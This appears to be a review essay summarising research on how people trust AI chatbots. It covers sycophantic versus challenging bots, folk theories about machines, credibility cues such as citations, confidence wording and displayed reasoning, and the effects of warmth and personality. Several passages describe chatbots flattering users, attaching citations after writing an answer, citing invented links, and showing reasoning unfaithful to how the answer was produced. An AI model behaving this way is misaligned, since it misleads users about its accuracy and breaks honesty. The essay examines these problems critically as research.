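In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels. Of these, 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3 percent expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said its advice was the most objective. So people can recognise the merits of an AI that challenges them and still prefer another. Each conversation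 lasted only three turns, which may favour whichever AI is immediately pleasant.

Ibrahim and colleagues also used a second pass through the model to remove validating language from the neutral AI's responses, which made it more reserved than a normal chatbot. The result therefore doesn't contradict the idea that ordinary chatbots are already agreeable enough for most people.

### Balanced, reinforcing and opposing chatbots

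Trust in an AI and openness to its arguments can move in opposite directions. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, 83 people discussed with a chatbot whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. Each person's chatbot, built on GPT-3.5, either always supported their view, always opposed it, or gave one argument for it and one against. They then discussed the same question with a person who disagreed with them and who was secretly a research assistant following a script.

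| Chatbot | Trust (1 to 7) | Changed position after the chatbot | Turns expressing agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% | 39% |
| Reinforcing | 5.17 | 33% | 49% |
| Opposing | 4.56 | 59% | 31% |

The opposing chatbot was the least trusted by a clear margin, yet more people changed their position after talking to it than after talking to the others. Only the difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically significant. The measure of change is also rough, because any move between agreeing, disagreeing and being unsure counted, and a third of the people whose chatbot supported them also changed position. Participants often praised the opposing chatbot's logic, though three of the 27 who used it found it pushy or rigid.

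The topic probably helped, because few people build their identity around the link between growth and pollution or consider themselves experts on it. A chatbot that argued against people's religious beliefs might lose as much trust without changing any minds.

### How a chatbot's style affects later conversations with people

The last column of the table suggests that people carry a chatbot's manner into their next conversation. Users of the reinforcing chatbot expressed more agreement with the research assistant than users of the opposing one. They also tended to describe the assistant as friendly, whereas the opposing group talked more about the quality of the reasoning. However, the analysis treated 502 turns from only 83 people as independent, so the difference in agreement is less certain than it looks.

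Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest used no AI. By the end, the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from their AI as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent no less time with other people.

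The researchers think the sycophantic AI affected satisfaction because an AI that always understands makes friends seem like harder work. The neutral group felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the effect on satisfaction. In a separate experiment, people who had just had one conversation with the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them, and were more likely to feel they had already talked the problem through enough.

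These effects are small, and the researchers chose topics where flattery could do the most harm because the user was considering something unwise. The challenging AI left people feeling less understood and less certain of their views than the sycophantic one did, but their general mood was no different. The main comparisons about friends and family were between the sycophantic and neutral AIs, so they don't show whether three weeks of challenge would make people more patient with friends who disagree with them or just tired of disagreement.

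### Dismissing a machine or listening to it

Researchers in Michigan reported in September 2026 that people discount an AI that disagrees with them. IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments with similar results, at least under some conditions. When events had matched people's expectations, they tended to dismiss contradictory suggestions from an AI, often assuming that it was malfunctioning. They responded differently when something unexpected had happened.

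*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which disagreement persuaded people more when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a person. Participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a human, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the participant's view. People who thought they were talking to an AI used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position.

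Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing another person's mind, but many see little point in arguing with an AI because they assume it has no real opinions or that its position is hard-coded. Arguing strengthens people's existing views by making them come up with reasons for them, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. This is another reason to be cautious about the longer replies in Hall and Hart's experiment, since some of the extra writing may have been people talking themselves further into their original position.

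These findings conflict less than they seem to because the studies made different comparisons. Tomaino and Jung compared how people responded to disagreement from an AI and to the same disagreement from a supposed human. People could trust an AI less for disagreeing, as they did with the opposing chatbot, and still resist it less than they would a person.

The task may explain more. Tomaino reports that the AI lost its relative advantage when participants received a one-way message, since they could not argue with either source. Its advantage also shrank when the researchers said that the AI could be persuaded, or gave participants the goal of persuading it. A recommendation on a screen is more like a one-way message than a conversation, and the user can easily reject it at a glance by assuming a fault in the AI. In a conversation, the AI can answer the user's first objection, and a user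 who sees no point in raising a second may listen instead.

Stakes and strength of opinion are less convincing explanations. Tomaino and Jung's participants had little to lose by giving way on what time of day to exercise. But in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots argued against the most polarised political views of 1,035 people, and those views became less extreme. Strong opinions can therefore change, although the conspiracy believers who cared most about their theory shifted less than others did.

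Strong opinions might instead remove the benefit of the "AI" label. According to Carnegie Mellon University, DebunkBot reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether the researchers described it as an AI or as a human. People who already have a case prepared may argue with anybody, so the label would make little difference. However, PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes a debate study in which people who thought they were facing an AI changed their opinions more. The participants were guessing, and those who guessed "AI" may have differed from the rest in other ways. An experiment that randomly assigned both the label and the chance to reply, and covered topics people care about and topics they don't, would show which explanation is right.

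### "I can't argue with a computer"

Tomaino's explanation depends on people's *folk theories* about the machine, meaning their intuitive explanations of how it works. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) use their reading of the DebunkBot transcripts to show how these theories help people resist.

Some participants treated the chatbot as naive. One said that it "can't distinguish nuance" and took anything in writing as the truth, and another said that it saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows". Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, because people attribute a human failing to the machine and dismiss its arguments on that basis. Others thought they were really dealing with the chatbot's makers, and said in various ways that liberals program all AI chatbots. A third group rejected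 the idea of having a conversation with a chatbot at all, including one participant who told it, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses."

These theories call for different responses. A chatbot could answer the charge of naivety by showing that it had weighed the reliability of an official source. That would not persuade a user who objects to the company behind the chatbot, since every further argument would come from the same company. More evidence is also unlikely to persuade someone who refuses to talk to a machine.

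The same folk theory, that there is no point in arguing with a machine, can also have opposite effects. It led Tomaino's participants to listen, but when one of the angry DebunkBot users wrote "I can't argue with a computer", they meant that the exchange was worthless. They may have reacted differently because they had more to lose by giving way. Someone defending an important belief has to answer the argument or leave, whereas someone with a mild preference for morning exercise can let it go.

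The transcripts can't prove that folk theories about AI cause resistance, because someone who has already decided not to change their mind may make whatever complaint about machines occurs to them. Wardle and colleagues also focused on people who resisted, whereas the average participant became less sure of the theory under discussion. The researchers recommend asking people before a conversation what they think the system knows and whose interests it serves, to test whether those beliefs predict who resists. They also warn that a bad experience might strengthen someone's belief or turn them against chatbots in general.

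Folk theories about machines can also change. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that a more conversational chatbot weakens people's assumption that machines lack human intuition. A designer could therefore reduce one source of resistance by making the chatbot more conversational, without improving its arguments.

### Does balance buy acceptance?

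Presenting several viewpoints seems to avoid the penalty for disagreeing, but it does not seem to appeal to people more than agreement does. People trusted the balanced chatbot far more than the opposing one, but not significantly more than the reinforcing one. The balanced chatbot changed about half as many minds as the opposing one. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, people found a neutral AI that presented several perspectives less helpful and less understanding than the sycophantic one.

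Presenting both sides can also mislead. *False balance* means giving two sides similar weight when the evidence clearly favours one. Suppose 18 of 20 towns gained trade after closing their high streets to cars. A chatbot told to give one argument for each side would describe one town that gained and one that lost. Both examples would be true, but together they would make the result look like an even split. A user who opposed the closures would probably find this fair, and might rate it higher than an accurate summary.

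Whether growth helps the environment is unsettled, so giving an argument on each side did little harm in that experiment. On a conspiracy theory, the same rule would make the chatbot supply a new argument for a false belief every time it argued against that belief. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had correct answers. On those, people's choices converged more when the AI mentioned a number close to the right one. A chatbot that supported a high and a low estimate equally would have been less useful to people doing those tasks.

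A chatbot can mention both sides without treating them as equal. In the high street example, it could say that 18 of the 20 towns gained trade, then describe the two that lost it and what they had in common. A user who is sure that closures ruin shops would probably still approve of the chatbot less for contradicting them, but they would learn how strong the case for closures is as well as what each side says.

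## Which features of an answer make it seem credible?

Someone who keeps listening to an AI that disagrees with them still has to judge whether each answer is true. Few people can check a claim about shop takings on the spot, so they rely on cues on the screen, such as a link, a confident phrase or a percentage. Most credibility cues that researchers have tested change how much people trust an answer, but few help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

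*Discrimination* here means the gap between how often people believe right answers and how often they believe wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot's users believe 70 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones, a gap of 20 points. Its designers then add a neat list of references to every answer, and users now believe 80 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. They trust the chatbot more but are no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If belief in right answers had risen to 80 percent while belief in wrong answers fell to 40 percent, the gap would have doubled to 40 points.

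A cue can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between the two and people notice the difference. In many experiments, researchers assign the cue at random, so it is unrelated to accuracy. Those experiments show how far people will follow an uninformative cue, but not whether a cue that reflected accuracy would help them.

### Citations and source links

A citation suggests that someone outside the conversation supports the claim and that the user could check the source, which can reassure even users who never check.

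In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people each asked ten questions of their own. ChatGPT's answers were cut to at most three sentences and came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got random citations taken from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

One citation raised trust as much as five did. People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. Participants could see a link's address by hovering over its number, but they did this for fewer than 10 percent of the answers with citations. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues infer that people check when they are already suspicious, but a disappointing link could also have caused the suspicion.

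Even the relevant citations played no part in producing the answers. ChatGPT wrote each answer first, and the researchers' software then searched Google for pages that matched it. Any chatbot could add links to an unsupported claim in the same way.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 people representative of American adults saw AI-written search results on nine subjects, such as gun control and vaccines. Links made people trust the results more and made them more willing to share them, and broken or invented links had as much effect as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people without a college degree, but links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine subjects.

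The links in the two experiments were bad in different ways, which may explain why the results seem to disagree. A random link about aquariums under an answer about tax is obviously wrong to anyone who sees its address, while an invented link can look exactly like a real one until somebody clicks on it. People may therefore notice irrelevant sources more easily than nonexistent ones.

The type of question also matters. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers from chatbots that search documents before writing. Naming the source raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions; people largely ignored it on subjective ones.

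*Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that observed 20 people using the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy without making people feel they needed to check them. People who did check often went to the same sources as Copilot, which could reveal a misquotation but not a mistake in the source itself.

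### Do citations go with better answers?

Comparisons between chatbots provide little evidence that answers with citations are more accurate, so they give users little reason to rely on citations without opening them. According to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest citation rate of the models tested (84.7 percent) but the third-highest accuracy (93.7 percent). GPT-5 had the second-highest citation rate (97.8 percent) but ranked fifth in accuracy (85 percent). A missing citation may still be a weak warning sign. On news in Hindi, the chatbots gave fewer citations and less accurate answers, perhaps because their searches found less relevant material.

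Source quality is a separate problem. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a referendum. Experts who reviewed the service's answers based on web searches objected to the sources in over a third of them, usually because a source was unreliable or had little to do with the question. Fluent answers that addressed the question could still rest on such sources, so users couldn't have spotted the problem from the writing.

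A chatbot can also make an answer seem credible by mentioning an authority without citing a source. "According to the council's own figures, takings fell" sounds well supported, but it doesn't tell the user where to find the figures. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 answers from real conversations and found phrases invoking research, reports, experts or other authorities in 31.9 percent of them and a written web address in 1.33 percent. Answers that mentioned an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

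That ratio of 24 to 1 is probably too high. When a person checked a sample of the phrases, only about two thirds invoked an authority, which lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1. The published records may also have lost some links that users could see at the time. Even so, these phrases take only a few words and give users no link to open.

### Evidence that people can read without leaving the page

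People use sources more when they can reach them easily. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict on the same screen before either using the verdict or deciding that the claim needed more research.

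In this experiment, 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies with links to outside pages, 10 to 28 percent of people clicked on them. Participants used 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones, a gap of 37 points. Most cues don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones this well, but every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the documents caused.

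Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. These explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. But they partly replaced reading the evidence, since 55 to 57 percent of people with an explanation opened every document, compared with 83 percent of people without one.

Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, so participants looked for other signs of quality. One said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the screen didn't show who the sources were. The researchers concluded that the numbers alone had made the evidence credible, so invented statistics would presumably have worked as well. This effect may be one reason why answers with a higher density of claims tend to be more persuasive.

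*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the right kind of citation can help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. Its chatbot analysed data, and each citation opened a small window showing the steps and results behind a claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate. For incorrect claims, they also worked better than showing the code, presumably because the steps were easier to follow.

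A claim takes much more work to check when a chatbot links to a long report than when it shows the relevant passage. If it says that trade on Station Road fell by 8 percent, a link to the council's home page does not support the figure. Showing the sentence and the table that contain the figure would let the user check which street and year it covers.

### Confident and hedged wording

Readers treat "It's definitely" and "I think it's" differently, even though the two phrases take about the same effort to write. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often confident answers were wrong and how often people relied on them.

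Researchers first had models answer exam questions in five languages and include a phrase showing how sure they were. Across these languages, 15 percent of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong. The researchers then recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. Participants saw difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. On average, they relied on confidently worded replies about 65 percent of the time.

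Rathi and colleagues combined the two rates:

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers people rely on × share of those answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o in English, this is 0.663 × 0.113, or about 7.5 percent. In Japanese it is 0.789 × 0.149, or nearly 12 percent. The formula assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. The study's design made this true, because participants never saw the answers, but a user who reads that Kiribati's capital is Paris may well reject it. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer models get fewer exam questions wrong, which lowers the risk unless people rely on them more.

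Hedging reduces reliance, but how much depends on the language. In Japanese, where hedges are common in ordinary speech, GPT-4o worded most of its answers weakly. Bilingual people relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English, presumably because they took the hedges as normal phrasing rather than as a warning. If a model hedged every answer in English, its users might learn to ignore hedges too.

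People read a plain statement as confident, so leaving out words like "definitely" does not solve the problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also reports that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident ones, correct or not. Training can therefore reward confidence much as it rewards sycophancy.

Even a reader who paid close attention to how confident the wording was would have learned little about whether an answer was accurate. GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, and the two Llama models in the study were about equally accurate however sure they sounded. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated an average confidence of 94 percent regardless of how good their explanations were.

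### Marking the uncertain parts

Some designers use colour instead of words to show how confident the AI is. Li and Aral highlighted parts of the AI's text in orange where its confidence was low, and in one version also used green where it was high. Both versions lowered trust. People may have taken any marking as a reminder that the AI could be wrong.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared marking uncertainty in individual words, in the relations between things mentioned in the answer, and in the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more but didn't help them find its errors. Marking relations did not increase agreement, but people clicked on fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied more on the AI. Some apparently relied on the marks instead of checking the answer.

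These results differ in direction from Li and Aral's, but the experiments measured different things. Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted a text they had been given, whereas the other study recorded people's decisions. The results could both hold, because someone can feel less sure about an AI and still find no reason to overrule it.

Hedged wording may prompt slightly more questions. In Biswas and Lin's records, users were a little more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation after an answer containing a hedge. In technical conversations, hedges were also associated with fewer direct objections. The records can't show that hedges caused the questions, since models may hedge more on subjects that people would have questioned anyway.

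### Displayed reasoning

Many chatbots now show reasoning steps beside the answer. The steps give users more to check, but they also make the answer look carefully thought out.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people six factual questions each, with a model's answer and reasoning, and asked them to accept or reject each answer. The reasoning was either sound or contained a deliberate error, and it ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

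| Version of the reasoning | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 94% | 4.09 |
| Containing an error | 86% | 3.81 |
| Ending with a sentence of certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| Ending with neither | 91% | 3.97 |
| Ending with a sentence of doubt | 84% | 3.75 |

People responded to errors in the reasoning, but they responded more to whether the closing sentence expressed certainty or doubt. The difference between certainty and doubt was 12 percentage points, compared with 8 between sound and faulty reasoning. The closing sentence contained no information about the question, and the researchers used it equally with good and bad reasoning.

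Noticing a faulty step does not always lead to a better decision either. In the researchers' example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The reasoning wrongly places Miami in California and then contradicts itself, but the final answer, no, is correct. Anyone who rejected that answer because of the faulty step would have been wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can spot bad reasoning than that they can spot wrong answers.

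Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared: immediately, after a delay, or when the user pressed a button. The timing made no significant difference, but with only about 23 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest one. Participants said they liked separate steps because they could see where an error had occurred.

A model may not have reached its answer by the steps it gives, even if those steps are flawless. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, by a different Sun (2026), distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how understandable and coherent it seems to people) from its faithfulness (how well it matches what the model did). Users can judge only plausibility by reading the explanation, so a chatbot could give a respectable reason for an answer it had produced in some other way.

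### A line about "thinking"

*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested a much shorter display that contained no reasoning. In the study, 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before the advice appeared, two groups saw a five-second panel in which the chatbot appeared to be thinking. One version of the panel promised empathy, and the other promised expert guidance and reliable knowledge. A third group saw no panel.

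A chatbot gave advice to three groups of people. One group saw only the advice, while the other two also saw a panel showing an expert or an empathetic version of the chatbot's "thinking". The chatbot used a separate instruction to write the "thinking", but the instructions for the advice were the same in all three groups. People who saw the expert version still gave the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 from those who saw no panel. The empathetic version made the chatbot seem warmer but did not significantly raise that score.

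Only one of the four questions behind that score is about trust, and the other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user. Ratings of the chatbot's competence did not change significantly, so the panel may have made people feel understood more than it convinced them of the chatbot's expertise. But some participants took the promise literally. One said it confirmed that the information came from "what it considered reliable sources", although the chatbot had not consulted any.

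The experiment had no right or wrong answers, so it can't show whether the panel affected people's ability to tell good advice from bad. It is hard to see how the panel could have helped, since a chatbot can promise expert guidance before it gives any advice. The promise could also backfire, because some people who saw the empathetic version expected more personal advice than they got.

### Confidence labels

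A label such as "High confidence" or "85%" is a *factuality indicator*, a design feature meant to help people judge whether an answer is true. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied such indicators through interviews with eight AI users, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151.

Interviewees disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

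In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one question and its answer. The question was about snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and the answer was either right or wrong. Most participants also saw an indicator of high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right. All participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

Answers marked as high confidence scored 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence scored 3.62, the same averages that these participants gave to right and wrong answers. The confidence label therefore affected people's judgment about as much as correctness did, and a high-confidence label raised scores for right and wrong answers alike. Many people had no way to tell that the physics answer multiplied two numbers instead of dividing them, or that the drug dose was several times too high.

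Because the labels were unrelated to accuracy, they could not have improved discrimination in this experiment. A rough calculation suggests what honest labels might do. Suppose a chatbot gave the high label to 80 percent of its right answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones, and people responded to the labels just as they did here. The gap between right and wrong answers would then be

0.15 + (0.80 − 0.20) × 0.15 = 0.24 points

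compared with 0.15 when the labels were random. Perfect labels would raise it only to 0.30 on a five-point scale. People might respond more strongly to a label that had proved reliable over months, which a single screenshot can't test.

After the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, differences between the types of indicator disappeared, and correctness had a very large effect on trust. Trust fell most when wrong answers had been marked as high confidence. This may be partly because people trusted those answers more to begin with, but one interviewee expected to be "very mad" about a confident error and probably to stop using AI. Companies therefore have some reason to label confidence accurately, as long as users eventually find out about the errors.

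### Other people's ratings

Li and Aral also tested a line giving the percentage of users who had found an answer helpful. They picked the percentages at random, from 65 to 95 for the positive version and from 5 to 35 for the negative one. People trusted answers with high percentages more than those with low ones, as Sundar's bandwagon heuristic would predict.

Real ratings would contain more information, but some of it would reflect how agreeable the answers were rather than how accurate. In a town where most people oppose the road closure, arguments from the drivers' association chatbot might get higher ratings than a fair summary of the evidence.

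### Disclaimers about limits

Most chatbots carry a small notice that they can make mistakes. Researchers in Germany tested a more pointed warning in the first of two experiments published together in 2026. They showed 508 adults a conversation in which an invented chatbot, ChatAI, answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half the participants had first read that the chatbot's data came from unknown sources and might be of poor quality.

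The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem very slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. More than half the participants later answered incorrectly when asked whether they had received information on ChatAI's sources. The disclaimer still had no significant effect among those who answered correctly, so poor attention does not fully explain the result.

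Users can't tell from a general warning which sentence to doubt. Participants in this experiment saw only correct information about sunscreen, so a disclaimer that made them reject it would have done harm. The experiment also didn't test whether the disclaimer would have helped people recognise a false answer.

The second experiment, with 1,059 people, had no disclaimer. It attributed the same information to either ChatAI or a human scientist, and people rated the scientist as more trustworthy (5.64 out of 7, against 5.11) and more objective. This counts against the machine heuristic, at least for health advice. People also found the information more credible and objective when it appeared gradually, with typing indicators, as in a live chat, than all at once. The researchers had expected the opposite. The animation does not make the information more accurate, and any designer can add it.

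Explaining how an AI works can serve as advertising. Li and Aral showed some people Google's own description of its AI search, which covered drawbacks but also said that "high quality web results" reduced errors. On average, the description had no effect on trust, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the results more after reading it. These people were probably also the least able to judge it.

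### The cues compared

The last column of the table describes what it would take to fake each cue, meaning to produce it without the quality it suggests. Cues in the wording or layout take almost no effort to fake. Evidence takes more because readers may notice its flaws, but that protects only people who read it. A system's tone and apparent personality are also cues, and they can affect trust even when the features below stay the same.

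| Cue | Effect on trust | Effect on discrimination | How easily a designer can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation or source link | Usually raises it; one works as well as five | Little from the link alone, since invented links can work as well as valid ones | Very easily, by attaching links after writing the answer |
| Evidence on the same screen | Unclear; people who trusted the AI less used the evidence more | Probably improves it, most clearly when the evidence shows the steps behind a claim | With some effort, by inventing or selecting documents and figures |
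| Confident wording | Raises reliance compared with hedging | Little, because models sound sure when they are wrong | Very easily, with a word or two |
| Hedges and uncertainty marks | Hedges and coloured highlights lower it; marks on single words raised agreement | No better error detection from marks on single words | Very easily, by hedging at random or leaving hedges out |
| Displayed reasoning | Sound steps raise it and visible errors lower it | Helps people spot faulty steps, but a faulty step can accompany a right answer | Easily, with plausible steps that the model did not use |
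| Line about "thinking" | An expert-sounding line raised a combined score for understanding and trust | Not tested | Very easily, with a separate instruction |
| Confidence label or percentage | A high label raises it slightly compared with a low one, until people learn whether the answer was right | None when labels are random; honest labels might help a little | Very easily, by changing the label |
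| Other users' ratings | High ratings raise it compared with low ones | Not tested; the ratings in the experiment were random | Very easily, by inventing a percentage |
| General disclaimer | No significant effect | Not tested with false answers | Very easily, though it gains the designer little trust |

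## What do warmth, personality and personal tailoring add?

A chatbot can make the same argument in a friendly or flat tone, sound anxious or well organised, and explain its point in terms of the user's job. These choices affect people's opinions of the chatbot more reliably than their decisions. When researchers gave every participant the same counterarguments, the plainest assistant was the most persuasive.

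### Why designers expect friendliness to persuade

The expectation that warmth adds credibility comes largely from research on how people judge each other. According to the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology, people judge others by their warmth (whether they seem well-meaning) and their competence. These roughly match the two parts of credibility, perceived trustworthiness and perceived expertise. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites research in which warmth influenced trust in AI more than competence did. It also cites a study in which people who found a chatbot warm gave more to the charity it was collecting for. The charity study found only a correlation, and deciding to give may have made people see the chatbot as warmer.

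In a chatbot, *warmth* is a friendly, caring or praising style of language, which a designer can add with a line of instructions. People also tend to like a chatbot that agrees with their views, but warmth is separate from agreement because a chatbot can disagree warmly.

*Personalisation* means using information about the recipient to shape a message. One form, *contextualisation*, frames the message in a setting the recipient knows. For example, a chatbot might explain a flood barrier to a nurse by comparing the barrier's sensors to a heart monitor. This should reduce *psychological distance*, the feeling that a subject is remote from one's own life.

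Under the elaboration likelihood model, tailoring a message to a familiar setting could affect persuasion in two ways. The setting may act as a cue that the source deserves trust, which would help any argument. It may also make the subject seem relevant enough to think about, which helps a strong argument but makes the flaws in a weak one easier to notice. So even in theory, tailoring doesn't make every message more persuasive.

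### The flood-barrier experiment

Yazan and colleagues invented a subject so that nobody would already have an opinion about it. Their 407 British participants read about Harborview, a city facing worsening floods. The city had a proposal for barriers that would adjust automatically as sensors predicted changes in the water level. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended a budget to cover them, leaving less money for other public services. Participants said whether they approved of the budget and rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100.

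Participants then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4. The researchers gave it a fixed set of arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and told it not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts. Each answer had a one-sentence reply, three bullet points, and a closing sentence encouraging the participant to reconsider the budget. Warm versions also praised the question and added emojis. Tailored versions said they would use the participant's background, then drew analogies and terms from the person's work, studies or hobbies. Each participant got one of the four combinations of warmth and tailoring, then made the decision and rating again.

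| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts (points) | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 | 60% |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 | 58% |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 | 56% |

Either cue on its own cost the assistant 7 points or slightly more, although the plausible range for each loss runs from about 1 point to 14. If the two losses had simply added up, the warm, tailored assistant would have scored

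11.5 − 7.1 − 7.5 = −3.1

and so would have made people slightly more confident in the experts. Its actual score was 8.2, which was not significantly different from the plain assistant's. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, because the effect of one cue depends on whether the other is present.

Decisions hardly varied between the versions. In every group, more than half of the people who had approved the budget switched to rejecting it, while only about 10 percent of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. Each group had only about 70 initial approvers, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect of style. A 7-point change in confidence may also be too small to alter many yes-or-no choices.

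The people who switched had nothing at stake, and the scenario had no right answer, so the switches don't show that the assistant led anyone into a mistake. The study also had no group without an assistant, which makes it hard to say how many people would have changed their minds just from being asked again.

### Why the plain assistant may have done better

Yazan and colleagues suggest that the plain assistant seemed cold but competent. A decision about flood risk calls for accuracy, and earlier research found that people who want to be accurate are persuaded more by cold but competent sources than by warm but incompetent ones. Emojis can also make a writer seem less competent in a formal setting.

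The plain assistant did score highest on a scale the researchers call "competent trust", but the difference could have been due to chance. The scale is also a poor test of this explanation, because its three questions are about bias, honesty and integrity, which are closer to perceived trustworthiness than expertise.

Participants may instead have seen the praise and references to their hobbies as sales tactics. This would fit the persuasion knowledge model, but the researchers did not ask participants whether they felt manipulated.

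Tailoring may also have diluted the arguments, since it made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. But it lengthened the warm assistant's answers just as much and did no detectable harm there. A clash of styles is a better explanation, since a reference to someone's hobby may sound natural from a friendly assistant and odd from a formal one. However, a clash of styles doesn't explain why warmth hurt the assistant that made no personal references.

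Both cues also made the answers easier to read, so the comparison did not fully isolate their effects. When the researchers controlled for length and readability, the separate losses from warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant, but their interaction still was. Warmth may matter more when people are unsure whether to check a fact. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), by the same three researchers, linked warmth to accepting an AI's answers mainly under uncertainty.

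### Giving a chatbot a personality

A chatbot's *expressed personality* is the impression of character that its language creates. *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality* (Byeon, Oh and Hsieh, 2026) reports a study of how it affects the credibility of answers to three everyday questions, about landmarks in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each answer in the style of someone high or low in one of five personality traits. They assigned each of 190 people to one trait and asked them to rate the credibility of the answers from 1 to 7.

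| Trait | Credibility when high | Credibility when low |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness (careful, organised) | 5.57 | 3.85 |
| Agreeableness (kind, cooperative) | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Extraversion (outgoing, energetic) | 4.71 | 5.34 |
| Neuroticism (anxious, tense) | 4.58 | 5.20 |
| Openness (curious, original) | 4.87 | 5.06 |

All the differences except the one for openness were statistically significant. The researchers had expected outgoing chatbots to seem more credible, so the finding on extraversion surprised them. That finding was also weaker than the others and fell just short of significance when they analysed all five perceived traits together.

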